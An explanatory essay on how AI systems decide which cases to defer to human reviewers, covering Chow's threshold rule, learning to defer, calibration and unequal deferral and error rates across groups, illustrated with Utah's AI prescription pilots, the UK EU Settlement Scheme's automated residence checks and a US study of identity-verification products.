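# Unequal treatment and gaming where AI systems hand decisions to people

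## How AI systems decide which cases go to a person

Many organisations use AI systems that decide some cases on their own and send the rest to a person. On Facebook and other online platforms, an algorithm filters the content that is easiest to recognise as inappropriate, and human moderators screen what remains. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, give this as a working example and suggest that hospitals could similarly use X-ray models for triage. Deferral means sending a case to a person instead of letting the model decide it. The routing rule determines which cases the system defers, and its threshold is the value of a score, confidence level or data requirement at which the system switches between deciding a case and deferring it.

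Organisations let AI systems decide easy cases to save time, and keep human judgement for hard ones. As a result, two applicants with equally good cases can have them decided differently, one by the AI and the other by a person, and wait different lengths of time. Handing some cases to people can also widen the accuracy gap between groups, even while it raises accuracy overall. Anyone who learns how the system chooses which cases go to a person has a reason to try to influence where a case is sent.

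### Three kinds of routing rule

Some systems hand a case to a person when they have too little data. For example, a lender's model might need twelve months of repayment history. An applicant with a phone contract and a four-month-old credit card has what lenders call a thin file, so the system sends the application to an underwriter. It does this whether or not the applicant has paid on time, because the rule depends only on how much history there is.

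Other systems defer to a person when the model's confidence is low. A model that checks chest X-rays for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, might give one scan a 98% probability of being clear and another, with a faint line near the edge of the lung, 55%. If the threshold is 90%, the system decides the first scan itself and sends the second to a radiologist. This method is called selective prediction, abstention, or classification with a reject option. The confidence score is usually the highest probability the model gives to any answer.

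A category rule reserves whole types of case for people, regardless of how much data the system has or how confident the model is. For example, in October 2026 Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI system issues first prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The system treats only adults, prescribes only topical drugs (creams and gels), and does not handle severe acne. It can choose only among preapproved treatment pathways, based on facial images and structured clinical data, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's chief medical adviser said that the company's clinicians take over any case that needs a non-topical drug and any patient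 whose weekly check-ins show poor results.

Physicians' role shrinks as Utah's pilot of AI prescriptions grows. The fullest account, ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), quotes the company's own description. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it. In the next stage, of up to 500 patients, the system prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. After that, physicians check a 10% sample each month, plus every case with an escalation or a side effect. To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

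The software makes no final decisions for patients 1 to 100. From patient 101 on, it makes nearly all the final decisions within its category. The physician reviews the file later, but this is an audit rather than deferral because the patient may already be using the cream. Patients 100 and 101 could therefore have identical skin but different decision-makers.

The rules for which categories of cases go to a person can change while the cases stay the same. Utah's earlier pilot, with the company Doctronic, covered refills of 190 common drugs but excluded painkillers, injectables and ADHD drugs. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reported in January that a human doctor still had to issue the initial prescription. The Utah Department of Commerce's summary, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, also rules out controlled or addictive substances and changes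 to treatment plans. Nine months after the Axios report, a different company's system was writing first prescriptions for a different condition.

### Chow's rule

The standard method for setting the threshold in a confidence rule goes back to C. K. Chow's papers from 1957 and 1970. It only requires comparing the harm from a wrong decision with the burden of sending a case to a person.

Suppose a wrong decision costs 1, a right decision costs nothing, and a deferral costs c whatever the case. For a case with features x, let p(x) be the probability that the model gives to its top answer, and assume for now that this probability is accurate. If the model decides, it is wrong with probability 1 − p(x), so the expected cost of letting it decide is also 1 − p(x). The cost of deferring is c. Deferral is therefore cheaper when

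1 − p(x) > c, which is the same as p(x) < 1 − c.

The number c is the cost of a review divided by the cost of a wrong decision. If a bad loan decision costs a lender £2,000 on average and an underwriter's review costs £100, c is 0.05 and the system should defer every case below 95% confidence. If the review costs £400, c is 0.2 and the threshold drops to 80%. With only two possible answers, the more likely one always has a probability of at least one half, so the system never defers once c reaches 0.5.

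The same comparison works when some errors are worse than others, but a single confidence threshold is no longer enough. Suppose missing a collapsed lung carries a loss of 5 and a false alarm a loss of 1, and let q be the probability of a collapsed lung. Clearing the scan then has an expected loss of 5q, and flagging it has an expected loss of 1 − q. The system should defer when the smaller of the two exceeds c. If c is 0.3, it should defer every scan with q between 0.06 and 0.70. If both errors carried a loss of 1, that range would be 0.30 to 0.70. With the unequal losses, the system should therefore send a scan with a 10% chance of showing a collapsed lung to the radiologist, even though it is 90% confident that the scan is clear.

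### Adding the person's own error rate

Chow's rule applies the same penalty c to every deferral, which treats the person as equally good at every case. Learning to defer instead trains the routing rule to account for how well the person would do on each case.

Let e(x) be the probability that the person gets the case wrong, and let c now cover only the time and money that the review takes. Deferral then costs e(x) + c, and the system should defer when

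1 − p(x) > e(x) + c.

Whether a case goes to a person now depends on how much more likely the model is to be wrong than the person, not on the model's uncertainty alone. If review is free, the system should follow the rule that Mozannar and Sontag prove optimal and defer when the model's top probability is no higher than the person's chance of being right. Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026) state the general version in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, where the system defers if the model's expected loss exceeds the expert's by at least c, the cost of review.

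Four invented scans show the difference. The radiologist's time counts as 0.05 per scan and their average error rate over the four is 0.10, so a designer using Chow's rule would sensibly set c at 0.15, the sum of the two. Learning to defer instead adds 0.05 to the radiologist's error rate on each scan.

| Scan | Model's error rate | Radiologist's error rate | Chow's rule | Learning to defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
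| Clear image | 0.03 | 0.02 | keep | keep |
| Subtle sign that the patient's history explains | 0.12 | 0.01 | keep | defer |
| Blurred image | 0.30 | 0.32 | defer | keep |
| Unusual anatomy | 0.30 | 0.05 | defer | defer |

The two rules give different results for the middle rows. In one, the radiologist can read the patient's history and the model cannot, so the scan is worth handing over even though the model is fairly confident. In the other, neither can read the blurred image reliably, so deferring it adds delay without improving accuracy. Across the four scans, the total expected loss falls from 0.62 under Chow's rule to 0.49 under the other rule.

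Mozannar and Sontag turn this into an objective for training a system:

L(h, r) = E[ 1{h(X) ≠ Y} · 1{r(X) = 0} + 1{M ≠ Y} · 1{r(X) = 1} ]

Here h is the classifier and r is the routing rule, which equals 1 when the system defers. Y is the right answer, M is the person's answer, and 1{…} equals 1 when the statement inside is true and 0 when it is false. The objective is the average number of mistakes in the final decisions, counting the model's mistakes on the cases it keeps and the person's mistakes on the cases the system defers. If review has a cost, the designer adds c(x) for each deferred case, which may vary from case to case.

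Training needs the features of each past case, the right answer and the person's decision. Directly minimising the number of mistakes is computationally hard, so Mozannar and Sontag treat "defer" as one more possible answer and train on a smoother substitute for that count. Training always pushes the model towards the right answer, and also towards "defer" if the person was right. They prove that the ideal solution to the substitute matches the ideal solution to the original problem.

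Training the classifier and the routing rule together can make each person's route depend on their group, even when the designer aims only for accuracy. Mozannar and Sontag construct an example with two groups, in which the expert classifies the larger group perfectly and the model can only separate cases with a straight line. A model trained alone is fitted to both groups and probably separates the cases in neither. In the best joint solution, the model is fitted to the smaller group and the system sends everyone in the larger group to the expert.

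Many organisations buy or inherit a model that they cannot afford to retrain. They can leave the model fixed and learn only the rule that routes cases to a person, a setting that Soen and colleagues study.

In practice, the person's error rate, e(x), is the hard part to estimate. A lender never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so it can't check whether those refusals were correct. The error rate can also depend on which cases the person is sent. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) found in *Too Much of the Same* that people classified galaxy images less accurately when most of the deferred images belonged to one class.

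### Coverage, accuracy and calibration

Coverage is the share of cases that the model decides itself. The deferral rate is the share that goes to a person, or one minus coverage. Both can be measured overall or within a group. Selective accuracy is the model's accuracy on the cases it keeps. Suppose a system receives 1,000 scans, keeps 900 and gets 855 of those right. Its coverage is 90%, its deferral rate is 10% and its selective accuracy is 95%. If radiologists get 80 of the other 100 right, overall accuracy is 93.5%. A vendor who quotes only the 95% leaves out the people whose scans the system deferred.

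Designers often start from a coverage target, the share of cases the model should decide itself, instead of judging how bad a deferral is compared with an error. Pesenti and colleagues follow the usual procedure, which is to run the model on data held back from training and choose the confidence threshold that produces the target. The threshold still implies such a judgment. If a 90% target puts it at 72% confidence, the organisation is treating a deferral as 0.28 times as bad as an error, whether or not anyone there would defend that figure.

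A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that nine in ten of the cases it scores at 90% turn out correct. Chow's rule depends on calibration because it assumes p(x) is accurate, but a model that is well calibrated overall may not be so within each group. For example, a model could give 90% confidence to each of 1,000 cases and be right on 752 of the 800 from one group (94%) but only 148 of the 200 from another (74%). It would be right on 900 cases in total, so its calibration would look perfect. With c at 0.15, the system would keep every case because the stated error rate is only 10%. But the true error rate for the smaller group is 26%, so all 200 of its cases should have gone to a person.

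### Ambiguity and data scarcity

A model can report 60% confidence for two different reasons. One is ambiguity, where cases with identical records have different right answers, so a model trained on unlimited examples would still report 60%. The other is data scarcity, where there are too few records about a person, or too few similar people in the training data, to decide reliably.

When a model is uncertain because it has too little data, the remedy is more data of the same kind. Another six months of repayment history fills out a short credit record, and a few thousand more scans from an under-represented group let the model learn what is normal for that group. Neither would help with a scan that is itself ambiguous. Resolving that uncertainty, if it can be resolved, takes a new kind of information, such as a CT scan. The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty therefore depends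 partly on what information the organisation is willing to collect.

Pesenti and colleagues tested how a shortage of training examples affects which cases a model defers. They removed training examples of one class from three datasets, retrained the models each time, and held coverage at 90%, so the models always deferred 10% of cases. The reduced class then made up a much larger share of the deferred cases, even though its examples were no harder to interpret than before. On a hate-speech dataset, its share rose from about half to roughly nine-tenths under all three deferral methods they tried. On galaxy images, it rose from 51% to 90% under one method and from 46% to 67% under another.

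Their chest X-ray result is harder to interpret. Pneumothorax made up 3.2% of the training images, and at 90% coverage the three methods deferred between 38% and 48% of the pneumothorax cases. Rarity probably explains some of that, but a small pneumothorax may also be hard to see however many examples a model has trained on. Both results concern rare answers. I expect rare groups of people to fare similarly, but these experiments did not test that.

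A confidence score cannot show whether uncertainty comes from scarce data or from an ambiguous case. The score may even be high for a kind of case that was rare in the training data, which is one reason to keep a separate data requirement. One check is to train several models on different samples of the data and compare their predictions for a case. If the predictions differ, scarce data is the likely cause. If they are all near 60%, the case is more likely ambiguous. Disagreement among experts who have the same information also points to ambiguity.

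Whether deferral helps depends on why the model is uncertain. When an applicant has little credit history, an underwriter can ask for rent receipts to fill the gap. But a radiologist may read a blurred image no better than the model does. Soen and colleagues therefore argue that ambiguity is a good reason to defer only when the expert handles the case better than the model.

### What to write down about a real system

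An account of how an AI system defers cases to people should begin with what triggers deferral (the exact data requirement, confidence threshold or list of categories), when that rule took effect and who may change it. It should also include the routes that bypass the threshold. Nolla's patients, for example, can message a physician at any time. These facts should come from the document that binds the operator, because secondary accounts tend to depart from it. For the second stage of the Utah pilot, ABC News reports that physicians review cases at least weekly, while ASCO AI in Oncology reports daily review. KSL describes the stage as the next 500 or so patients, which would end it near patient 600 rather than patient 500. The binding document for the pilot is the safety protocol attached to the state's contract with the company, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office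 of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026). Changes to the protocol need the written agreement of all parties.

The next thing to record is whether the model and the reviewer can each approve cases, refuse them, or both. Some lenders might let software approve loans but leave every refusal to a person. Everyone the model would have refused is then deferred, so a group the model approves less often will be deferred more often for that reason alone. These powers can also determine whether legal limits on fully automated decisions apply. In Utah, the software may pick a listed treatment or issue no prescription, and in the first stage nothing reaches the patient until both physicians approve it.

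A comparison of the AI and human reviewers should measure how long each takes, including the slowest cases, because an average can hide a few people who waited for weeks. Nolla says its software produces a plan in 10 to 15 minutes, but ABC News gives no comparable figure for the two physicians.

Cases also differ in what happens while they wait for a person. A reported post may stay visible or disappear until a moderator reviews it. A borrower may lose the house before getting a decision. In the first stage of the Utah pilot, a waiting patient has no treatment, whereas in the second, the patient already has the drug while the safety check is pending. Whoever chose c probably counted the reviewer's time but not the applicant's. Mozannar and Sontag's objective can include both, because its deferral cost can vary from case to case, but someone has to add the applicant's wait to that cost.

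## Measuring which groups are sent to a person, and why

The first step in finding out whether a routing rule treats groups differently is to measure each group's deferral rate. For example, a lender's system might consider 10,000 applicants in a year, 9,000 from group A and 1,000 from group B. If it defers 720 people from group A (8%) and 300 from group B (30%), the overall deferral rate is 10.2%. This is close to group A's rate because most applicants belong to group A, so someone who sees only the overall rate can't tell that group B's is much higher.

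The underwriters see a different number. Their queue holds 1,020 applications, of which 300, or 29%, come from group B, although group B makes up only 10% of applicants. A group's share of the queue is

share of applicants × group's deferral rate ÷ overall deferral rate,

which here is 0.10 × 0.30 ÷ 0.102 = 0.29. The deferral rate is what matters to an applicant, who wants to know how likely a wait is. The share of the queue matters to whoever manages the reviewers, partly because a lopsided queue can make people less accurate. But a manager who looked only at the queue would find that seven in ten of the people waiting belong to group A, and might conclude that the rule mostly burdens them.

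Deferral rates are less reliable for small groups. With 1,000 people in group B, the 22-point gap has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 19 to 25 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. If group B had only 20 people and the system deferred six of them, the rate would still be 30%, but its 95% confidence interval would run from about 15% to 52%. Splitting applicants by sex, age and ethnicity at once soon produces groups this small.

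The results also depend on whether the organisation counts people or applications. Someone who withdraws a deferred application and tries again appears twice in a count of applications. Neither count includes people who give up before submitting, even if the data requirement put them off.

### Missing records, ambiguity and miscalibration

A group can have a high deferral rate because its members' records are incomplete, because their cases are ambiguous, or because the model's confidence scores for them are lower than its accuracy warrants. The invented gap between groups A and B might divide among these causes as follows.

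| Cause of deferral | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing records | 180 (2%) | 140 (14%) | 12 points |
| Genuine ambiguity | 450 (5%) | 60 (6%) | 1 point |
| Miscalibration | 90 (1%) | 100 (10%) | 9 points |
| Total | 720 (8%) | 300 (30%) | 22 points |

Ambiguity causes half of the deferrals but almost none of the gap. If the lender bought a new source of data that resolved every ambiguous case, the data would halve the queue but barely narrow the gap for group B.

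One way to test whether missing records cause the gap is to compare people from both groups whose records are equally complete. In this example, the system defers 6% of the group A applicants with complete records and 19% of those in group B. The gap falls from 22 points to about 13, so missing records explain a good part of it, but not all. A more direct test is to take applicants with long histories, delete months until their files are as thin as those of the people the system deferred, and run the system again. If it now defers them at the same rate, the thin files are the cause.

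When an applicant's records seem to be missing, the lender should first check whether they exist. They may be in a database that nobody connected to the system, or under a maiden name that the software failed to match. Asking for more paperwork would then make the applicant do extra work because of the lender's own fault. If the records really are missing, the lender can accept other evidence or collect more.

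Detecting miscalibration requires comparing the model's reported confidence with how often it is right. Suppose the threshold is 80% and the model reports 75% confidence on a set of group B cases, so the system defers them all. The lender finds the right answer for 100 of these cases, and the model had 90 of them right. Allowing for chance, its true accuracy on such cases is between 83% and 94%, which is above the threshold, so the system should have kept them.

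Recalibration fixes this by using past cases to learn how often the model is right at each reported confidence level, then correcting the figure, so that 75% becomes 90% for these applicants. Lowering the threshold to 75% for everyone would also let the model keep the group B cases, but it would then keep group A cases on which it reports 75% and is right only 75% of the time. The check requires knowing the right answers for deferred cases. An underwriter's decision is a poor substitute, because the underwriter may be wrong more often about the same group.

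If the reported confidence does match the model's accuracy, its uncertainty is justified, but more training examples might still reduce it. If experts with the same information often disagree, the cases are probably ambiguous and need a new kind of information. If the experts agree and the model is still unsure, its training data may include too few people like these. The lender can test this without collecting new data by cutting group A's training examples to the number it has for group B and retraining. If group A's deferral rate rises towards 30%, scarce training data is the likely cause.

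These causes overlap in real systems. A case that fails a data requirement often never gets a confidence score, so nobody can tell whether the model would also have been unsure about it. Running the model on those cases without acting on the result provides the missing scores.

### What happens when a class is rare in training

Pesenti and colleagues ran that kind of retraining experiment, but on label classes (right answers such as "pneumothorax" or "smooth galaxy") rather than groups of people. When they cut the training examples for one class, that class made up a much larger share of the deferred cases in the hate-speech data, the galaxy data, and a set of everyday photographs in ten categories. In the photographs, its share rose from about 6% to about 30%.

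One of the three deferral methods uses only the model's top probability, another compares the model's confidence with an estimate of human error, and the third trains the classifier and the deferral score together. All three over-deferred the rare class, so choosing a different one is unlikely to solve the problem. Deferring more cases did not help either. On the chest X-rays, the deferral rate for pneumothorax rose as coverage fell, reaching 100% at low coverage.

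The X-ray figures give the share of each class that was deferred, while the other figures are shares of the queue. If 3.2% of the test images showed pneumothorax, as in the training images, the 38% to 48% of those cases deferred at 90% coverage would make up only 12% to 16% of the radiologist's queue.

Part of this should carry over to groups of people, because a model has less to learn from when it has seen fewer examples of an answer or an ethnic group. But a rare answer has an extra disadvantage, because the model learns from its training data that the answer is unlikely. Even a fairly clear sign of pneumothorax, for example, may raise its probability to only 60%. A small ethnic group with the usual mix of sick and healthy patients doesn't have that disadvantage, and the model can use what it learned from other patients' lungs. The model may also be confident but wrong about patients in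 the small group, in which case the system defers too few of them.

A difference in deferral rates between label classes can still produce a gap between groups if the rare label is more common in one group. Suppose a system defers 40% of scans that show a collapsed lung and 9% of those that don't. If 3% of a group's scans show a collapsed lung, the system defers 9.9% of that group's scans. If 10% do, it defers 12.1%. A 31-point difference between classes thus produces a gap of about two points between groups, so the effect on a real group has to be measured for that group.

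### How the EU Settlement Scheme counts residence

The EU Settlement Scheme shows on a large scale what happens when a decision depends on records that some people lack. The UK launched it in 2018 so that citizens of the EU, the wider European Economic Area (EEA) and Switzerland who already lived in the country could stay after Brexit. People with five years' residence could get settled status, which is permanent. Those with less generally got pre-settled status, which is temporary and gives weaker access to benefits. By the end of 2025, the scheme had given status to over 5.8 million people, and an estimated 1.4 million held pre-settled status, according to the *EU Settlement Scheme (EUSS) status automation update* (2026) from the Home Office, the ministry that runs the scheme.

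Applicants to the EU Settlement Scheme can prove UK residence by giving their National Insurance number, which software uses to search the records of HM Revenue and Customs, the tax authority, and the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays most benefits. According to the Home Office's *EU Settlement Scheme* guidance on the check, last updated in January 2025, the software works backwards from the application date through seven tax years, looking for evidence of residence in each month. Most applicants who give the number need no other proof. The rest can upload documents for the missing months, and the Home Office does not refuse anyone on the automated result alone.

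The original automated check credited different amounts of residence for the same length of time, depending on the type of record. The *Briefing on Issues with the Automated Residency Checks*, written by the Immigration Law Practitioners' Association (ILPA) for a parliamentary debate early in the scheme, sets out how the check counted each type.

| Record | Residence it counted for |
|---|---|
| Payroll tax (PAYE) | Each month with a record |
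| Self-assessment tax return | The whole tax year |
| Jobseeker's Allowance, Maternity Allowance | Every month from start to end |
| Universal Credit, Carer's Allowance, disability benefits and some others | Complete blocks of 12 months; anything shorter than 12 months counted as one month |
| State pension | No count needed; settled status offered at once |
| Child Benefit, tax credits | Nothing |

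Under these rules, an employee with 23 months of payslips was credited with 23 months of residence, but a carer who had received Carer's Allowance for the same 23 months was credited with 12. Eleven months of Carer's Allowance counted as one. The carer had lived in the country as long as the employee, and her record was shorter because of how the software counted the government's payments to her. ILPA warned that counting benefits this way could discriminate against disabled people, and that leaving out Child Benefit and tax credits could discriminate against women, who are more likely to receive them.

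Sometimes the check misses records that would count in full. The Home Office guidance lists reasons including an employer who spelled the name differently, a maiden name the applicant left off the form, and a benefit claim in a partner's name. Self-employed people have no record for the months since their last tax return. The Home Office won't tell applicants why the check failed to cover all their residence, saying this could help identity thieves. An applicant learns which months are missing, but not whether the cause is a gap in her records or a failed match.

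A deferral rate for this check would probably understate the problem. If the software finds only enough evidence for pre-settled status and the applicant accepts that result, the Home Office asks for nothing more. Someone who was entitled to settled status but didn't realise it, or couldn't face finding old bank statements, would look like a case the system had handled without human help.

### Automatic upgrades and the people they miss

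In January 2025, the Home Office began converting some people from pre-settled to settled status without an application, and it had made 87,000 of these automatic grants by the end of that year. At first, the system checked for residence in at least six months of every twelve. Since 9 April 2026, it has checked for tax and benefit records covering any 30 of the last 60 months.

The new rule helps people whose records have one long gap. A woman who worked for 36 months and then looked after a child for 24, with no earnings and no benefit that counted, would have failed the old test because of the two empty years. Her 36 months of work are enough under the new one. If she had worked for only 28, she would fall two months short, despite having lived in the UK for all 60 months.

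Other people cannot get an automatic grant, however complete their records are. The Home Office excludes family members from outside the EEA, family members of any nationality who joined a relative under the scheme, anyone under 18, people who later obtained another UK immigration status, and those whose claim depends on special rules, such as "derivative rights". Joining family members alone made up 21% of the about 1.3 million people with pre-settled status at the end of March 2026, according to *EU Settlement Scheme Statistics*, a page by the3million, which campaigns for EU citizens in the UK.

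A case that fails the automatic check does not always go to a person. According to a June letter from the Home Office (2026) to the3million, the system extends the person's pre-settled status by five years and checks travel records once to estimate how long they have been abroad. Caseworkers start with the people who have the longest absences, and may remove their status. They may also review people with the shortest absences and grant settled status by hand, but only if they have time. If nobody picks up a case within six weeks, it drops off the priority list for removal and the person keeps pre-settled status.

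Someone who has lived in the UK throughout but has few tax records will probably keep a temporary status until she applies for the permanent one herself, which can mean months of waiting. If she never applies, the system will check her records again shortly before the extension runs out. A yearly report on this scheme should count people like her separately, because the software did not decide in their favour and no person examined their case.

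### Why women in atypical work leave thinner records

Juverdeanu and Yong (2026), in *The Legacy of EU Citizenship Status in the EU Settlement Scheme*, argue that the checks particularly disadvantage migrant women in atypical work, by which they mean part-time jobs, interrupted careers and unpaid care. At the end of 2023, 37% of employed women in the UK worked part-time, compared with 14% of men. A quarter of women aged 16 to 64 were neither working nor looking for work, compared with 18% of men. One study they cite found that mothers' employment fell from over 90% before having a child to 75% in the year after, while fathers' barely changed.

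Months without pay leave gaps in a woman's record, though she may be living on a partner's income or on benefits that the check leaves out. Part-time work need not cause gaps by itself, because a payroll entry counts for the month whatever the hours. Women also change their names on marriage more often than men do, and the software may then fail to match them. The Home Office acknowledged most of this in an equality statement in 2020 and defended the checks as proportionate.

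In 2022, 80% of EU-born women in the UK had jobs, compared with 73% of UK-born women. For the scheme, however, the relevant comparison is with men from the same countries. Juverdeanu and Yong report an employment gap between the sexes of 2% for the older EU member states, 8% for the central European and Baltic countries that joined later, and 13% for Romania and Bulgaria. If missing months explain why women get fewer automatic grants, the difference between men's and women's automatic grants should be largest among Romanians and Bulgarians. Romanians have made more applications to the scheme than any other nationality.

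Nobody outside the Home Office can check that prediction. For years the department did not regularly publish the scheme's figures by gender, saying that the gender question was optional and the answers might be inaccurate. It also rejected a call from the official inspector of borders and immigration to collect more data on vulnerable applicants. When Juverdeanu and Yong asked how many applications had produced a detectable record and how many had needed more evidence, the department replied that it did not hold that level of detail. Their evidence shows that women are more likely to live in ways that leave gaps in the records, but not how many more women than men the check failed.

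The Home Office made a small improvement in August 2026 by adding applicants' sex to its tables. But the tables leave out the automatic grants, according to the Home Office's *How many Indefinite Leave (Settlement and EUSS settled status) grants* (2026), so readers still cannot compare men's and women's chances of getting one.

An overall rate can't be calculated either, because the Home Office has not published how many people it considered. It had made 115,770 automatic grants by the end of June 2026, but dividing that by everyone with pre-settled status would be misleading, since many had not yet been considered. The missing figure also makes the April change hard to judge. The3million expected the easier rule to produce more grants, but there were only 11,950 from April to June, fewer than in the previous quarter. The rule may have helped less than people hoped, or the system may have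 checked fewer people because the Home Office changed the timing of the checks in the same month. To settle this, the department would need to publish how many people it considered each quarter, how many it converted, and how many it did not convert because of an excluded category, a failed match or too few months, with each count split by sex and nationality.

### False rejections in online identity checks

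A US study of identity checks gives the group comparison that the Settlement Scheme lacks. Many American agencies ask people to prove their identity online by submitting a photo of an identity document and a selfie, which software compares. People may have to pass this check to get government benefits, and its use in unemployment insurance spread during and after the pandemic because of worries about fraud, according to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA testing finds variations in the accuracy of digital ID verification tech* (2024). The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs the government's sign-in service Login.gov, worked with university researchers to test whether such products reject some groups more than others.

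In *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification*, Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues (2024) tested five products on 3,991 people. Each participant used their own phone and went through all five in random order. The researchers measured false rejections, in which the software turns away a real person with a valid document. They checked the transactions by hand to exclude fraud, so different rates of cheating should not explain differences between groups.

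The researchers compared 13 groups of participants, defined by race or ethnicity, gender, age and skin tone. With that many comparisons, some group will usually look unusual by chance. To account for this, they drew 1,000 random resamples of the participants and recorded, for each one, the largest difference between any group's false rejection rate and its actual value. They used these differences to calculate a single margin for each product, and called a product inequitable if any group's actual rate differed from the product's average by more than that margin. The names in the table are code names.

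| Product | Average false rejection rate | Range that counted as equitable | Groups outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% | 6.0% to 15.0% | None |
| Badger | 14.3% | 6.4% to 22.2% | None |
| Wombat | 14.6% | 9.7% to 19.5% | Asian American and Pacific Islander participants, below it |
| Dingo | 15.8% | 10.3% to 21.3% | Black participants and those with darker skin, above it |
| Hedgehog | 53.1% | 44.9% to 61.3% | None |

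With Dingo, more than 21.3% of genuine Black participants failed the check, compared with 15.8% of participants overall. The same was true of people who described their skin as one of the four darkest of ten tones.

A product can be unfair even if no group is flagged. Badger's range is so wide that it could reject one group three times as often as another and still pass. Only 576 participants had the darker skin tones, which widened the margins. Fatima and colleagues note that this group's rates were also close to the upper limit for Hedgehog, Wombat and Badger. Hedgehog meets the statistical definition of equity but turns away more than half of the people it should accept. Anyone choosing between such products needs to see each group's rate and the width of its margin, as well as the pass or fail result.

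The study does not show why Dingo did worse for Black participants. A rejection could come from a poor photograph, the document check, the liveness check or the face comparison, and the researchers left separating these for later work. The right fix depends on the cause. If phone cameras take worse pictures of dark skin in dim rooms, the face-matching software lacks information, and better photo instructions might help. If the pictures are good but the matching scores are too low for one group, the vendor needs to correct the scores. GSA's *Equity Study reaches 4000 participants* lists some of the planned checks, including which step rejects the most people and whether newer or more expensive phones do better.

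What happens to a rejected person depends on the agency, and they are not always passed to a human reviewer. Fatima and colleagues mention fallbacks of enrolling in person, which is less convenient, and checks of a name, birth date and Social Security number, which are easier to defraud. Of every 1,000 genuine applicants, about 105 would need a fallback with Marmot and 531 with Hedgehog. If the fallback is a trip to a government office, it will be hardest for people who live far away or can't take time off work.

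The real numbers could be higher or lower. The study left out people who quit partway, who may have found the technology harder to use. But participants never learned whether they had passed, so those who failed had no reason to take a better photograph and try again.

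## Measuring errors among the cases the machine keeps

Deferral rates cover the cases that go to a person. For everyone else, the model's error rate matters. Deferring uncertain cases usually makes a model more accurate on the rest, because models tend to make more mistakes when they are unsure. But that improvement is an average, and the model can be less accurate for a particular group than if the system had deferred nobody.

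Suppose a lender tests a model on 1,100 past cases and then applies a confidence threshold.

| | No deferral | Accuracy | Deferred | Kept | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 900 right, 100 wrong | 90% | 100 right, 60 wrong | 800 right, 40 wrong | 95% |
| Group B | 60 right, 40 wrong | 60% | 25 right, 5 wrong | 35 right, 35 wrong | 50% |
| Everyone | 960 right, 140 wrong | 87% | 125 right, 65 wrong | 835 right, 75 wrong | 92% |

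In group A, the model has low confidence in most of its mistakes, so the threshold removes 60% of the wrong answers and only 11% of the right ones. In group B, the model is confident when it is wrong, so the threshold removes only an eighth of the wrong answers, along with more than 40% of the right ones. The model is now right only about half the time on the group B cases it keeps, while the lender's headline accuracy has risen by almost five points.

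Underwriters still decide the deferred cases, so group B as a whole may not be worse off. If they decide nine in ten of these cases correctly in both groups, final accuracy rises from 90% to 94.4% in group A and from 60% to 62% in group B. Group B's members are sent to an underwriter almost twice as often as group A's, but their accuracy rises by less than half as much.

### Five datasets with misleading cues

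Jones, Sagawa and colleagues found the same thing with real data in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020). They chose five datasets on which earlier work had shown that models relied on a misleading cue. In one, the task is to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) from chest X-rays. Doctors often treat it with a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It then misses patients who have the fluid but no tube, and these patients may not have been diagnosed yet.

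The researchers divided each dataset into groups, one for each combination of right answer and cue. They trained standard neural networks to be accurate on average, applied the same threshold to everyone, and tracked the group that had the lowest accuracy before the networks deferred any cases.

| Dataset | Task | Misleading cue | Usual worst group | Its accuracy as the system deferred more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
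| CelebA (202,599 photos) | Is this celebrity blond? | Gender | Blond men | Fell |
| Waterbirds (11,788 photos) | Waterbird or landbird? | Background | Waterbirds on land | Mixed |
| CheXpert-device (156,848 X-rays) | Is there fluid around the lung? | Tube or other support device | Fluid, no device | Mixed |
| CivilComments (448,000 comments) | Is the comment toxic? | Mention of Christianity | Toxic comments that mention it | Mixed |
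| MultiNLI (412,349 sentence pairs) | Does one sentence follow from the other, contradict it, or neither? | Words such as "never" | "Neither" pairs with such words | Rose slowly |

Average accuracy improved on all five datasets. On CelebA, however, the more confident the model was about a photo of a blond man, the more likely it was to be wrong. The problem was milder on MultiNLI, where keeping only half of all cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst, widening the gap between them from 12 points to 20. A second way of measuring confidence, which compares a network's answers when parts of it are randomly switched off, gave similar results.

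These groups depend on the right answer, which nobody knows when the system makes its decision, so a designer couldn't give blond men their own threshold. For a lender, the equivalent group would be applicants from group B who would have repaid. An audit that compares only ethnic groups or sexes could miss a problem that affects one kind of case within a group.

### Margins and accuracy-coverage curves

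Jones and colleagues explain their results with the margin, a number that combines the model's confidence with whether it was right. If the answer is right, the margin is the confidence. If it is wrong, the margin is the confidence with a minus sign. For a question with two possible answers, they measure confidence as

½ log( p ÷ (1 − p) ),

where p is the probability the model gives to its answer. This is 0 when p is 50% and about 1.1 when p is 90%. A confident right answer has a large positive margin, a confident mistake has a large negative one, and a guess is near zero.

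A threshold t removes the cases in the middle, with margins between −t and t. The model keeps its right answers at t and above and its wrong answers at −t and below. If F(m) is the share of a group's cases with a margin of m or less, the group's selective accuracy is

(1 − F(t)) ÷ (1 − F(t) + F(−t)).

The accuracy-coverage curve plots accuracy against coverage as t rises from zero. Its shape depends on how fast the two ends of the distribution shrink as t increases. Jones and colleagues found that the worst groups had a disproportionate number of cases at the far left of the distribution, where no reasonable threshold removes them.

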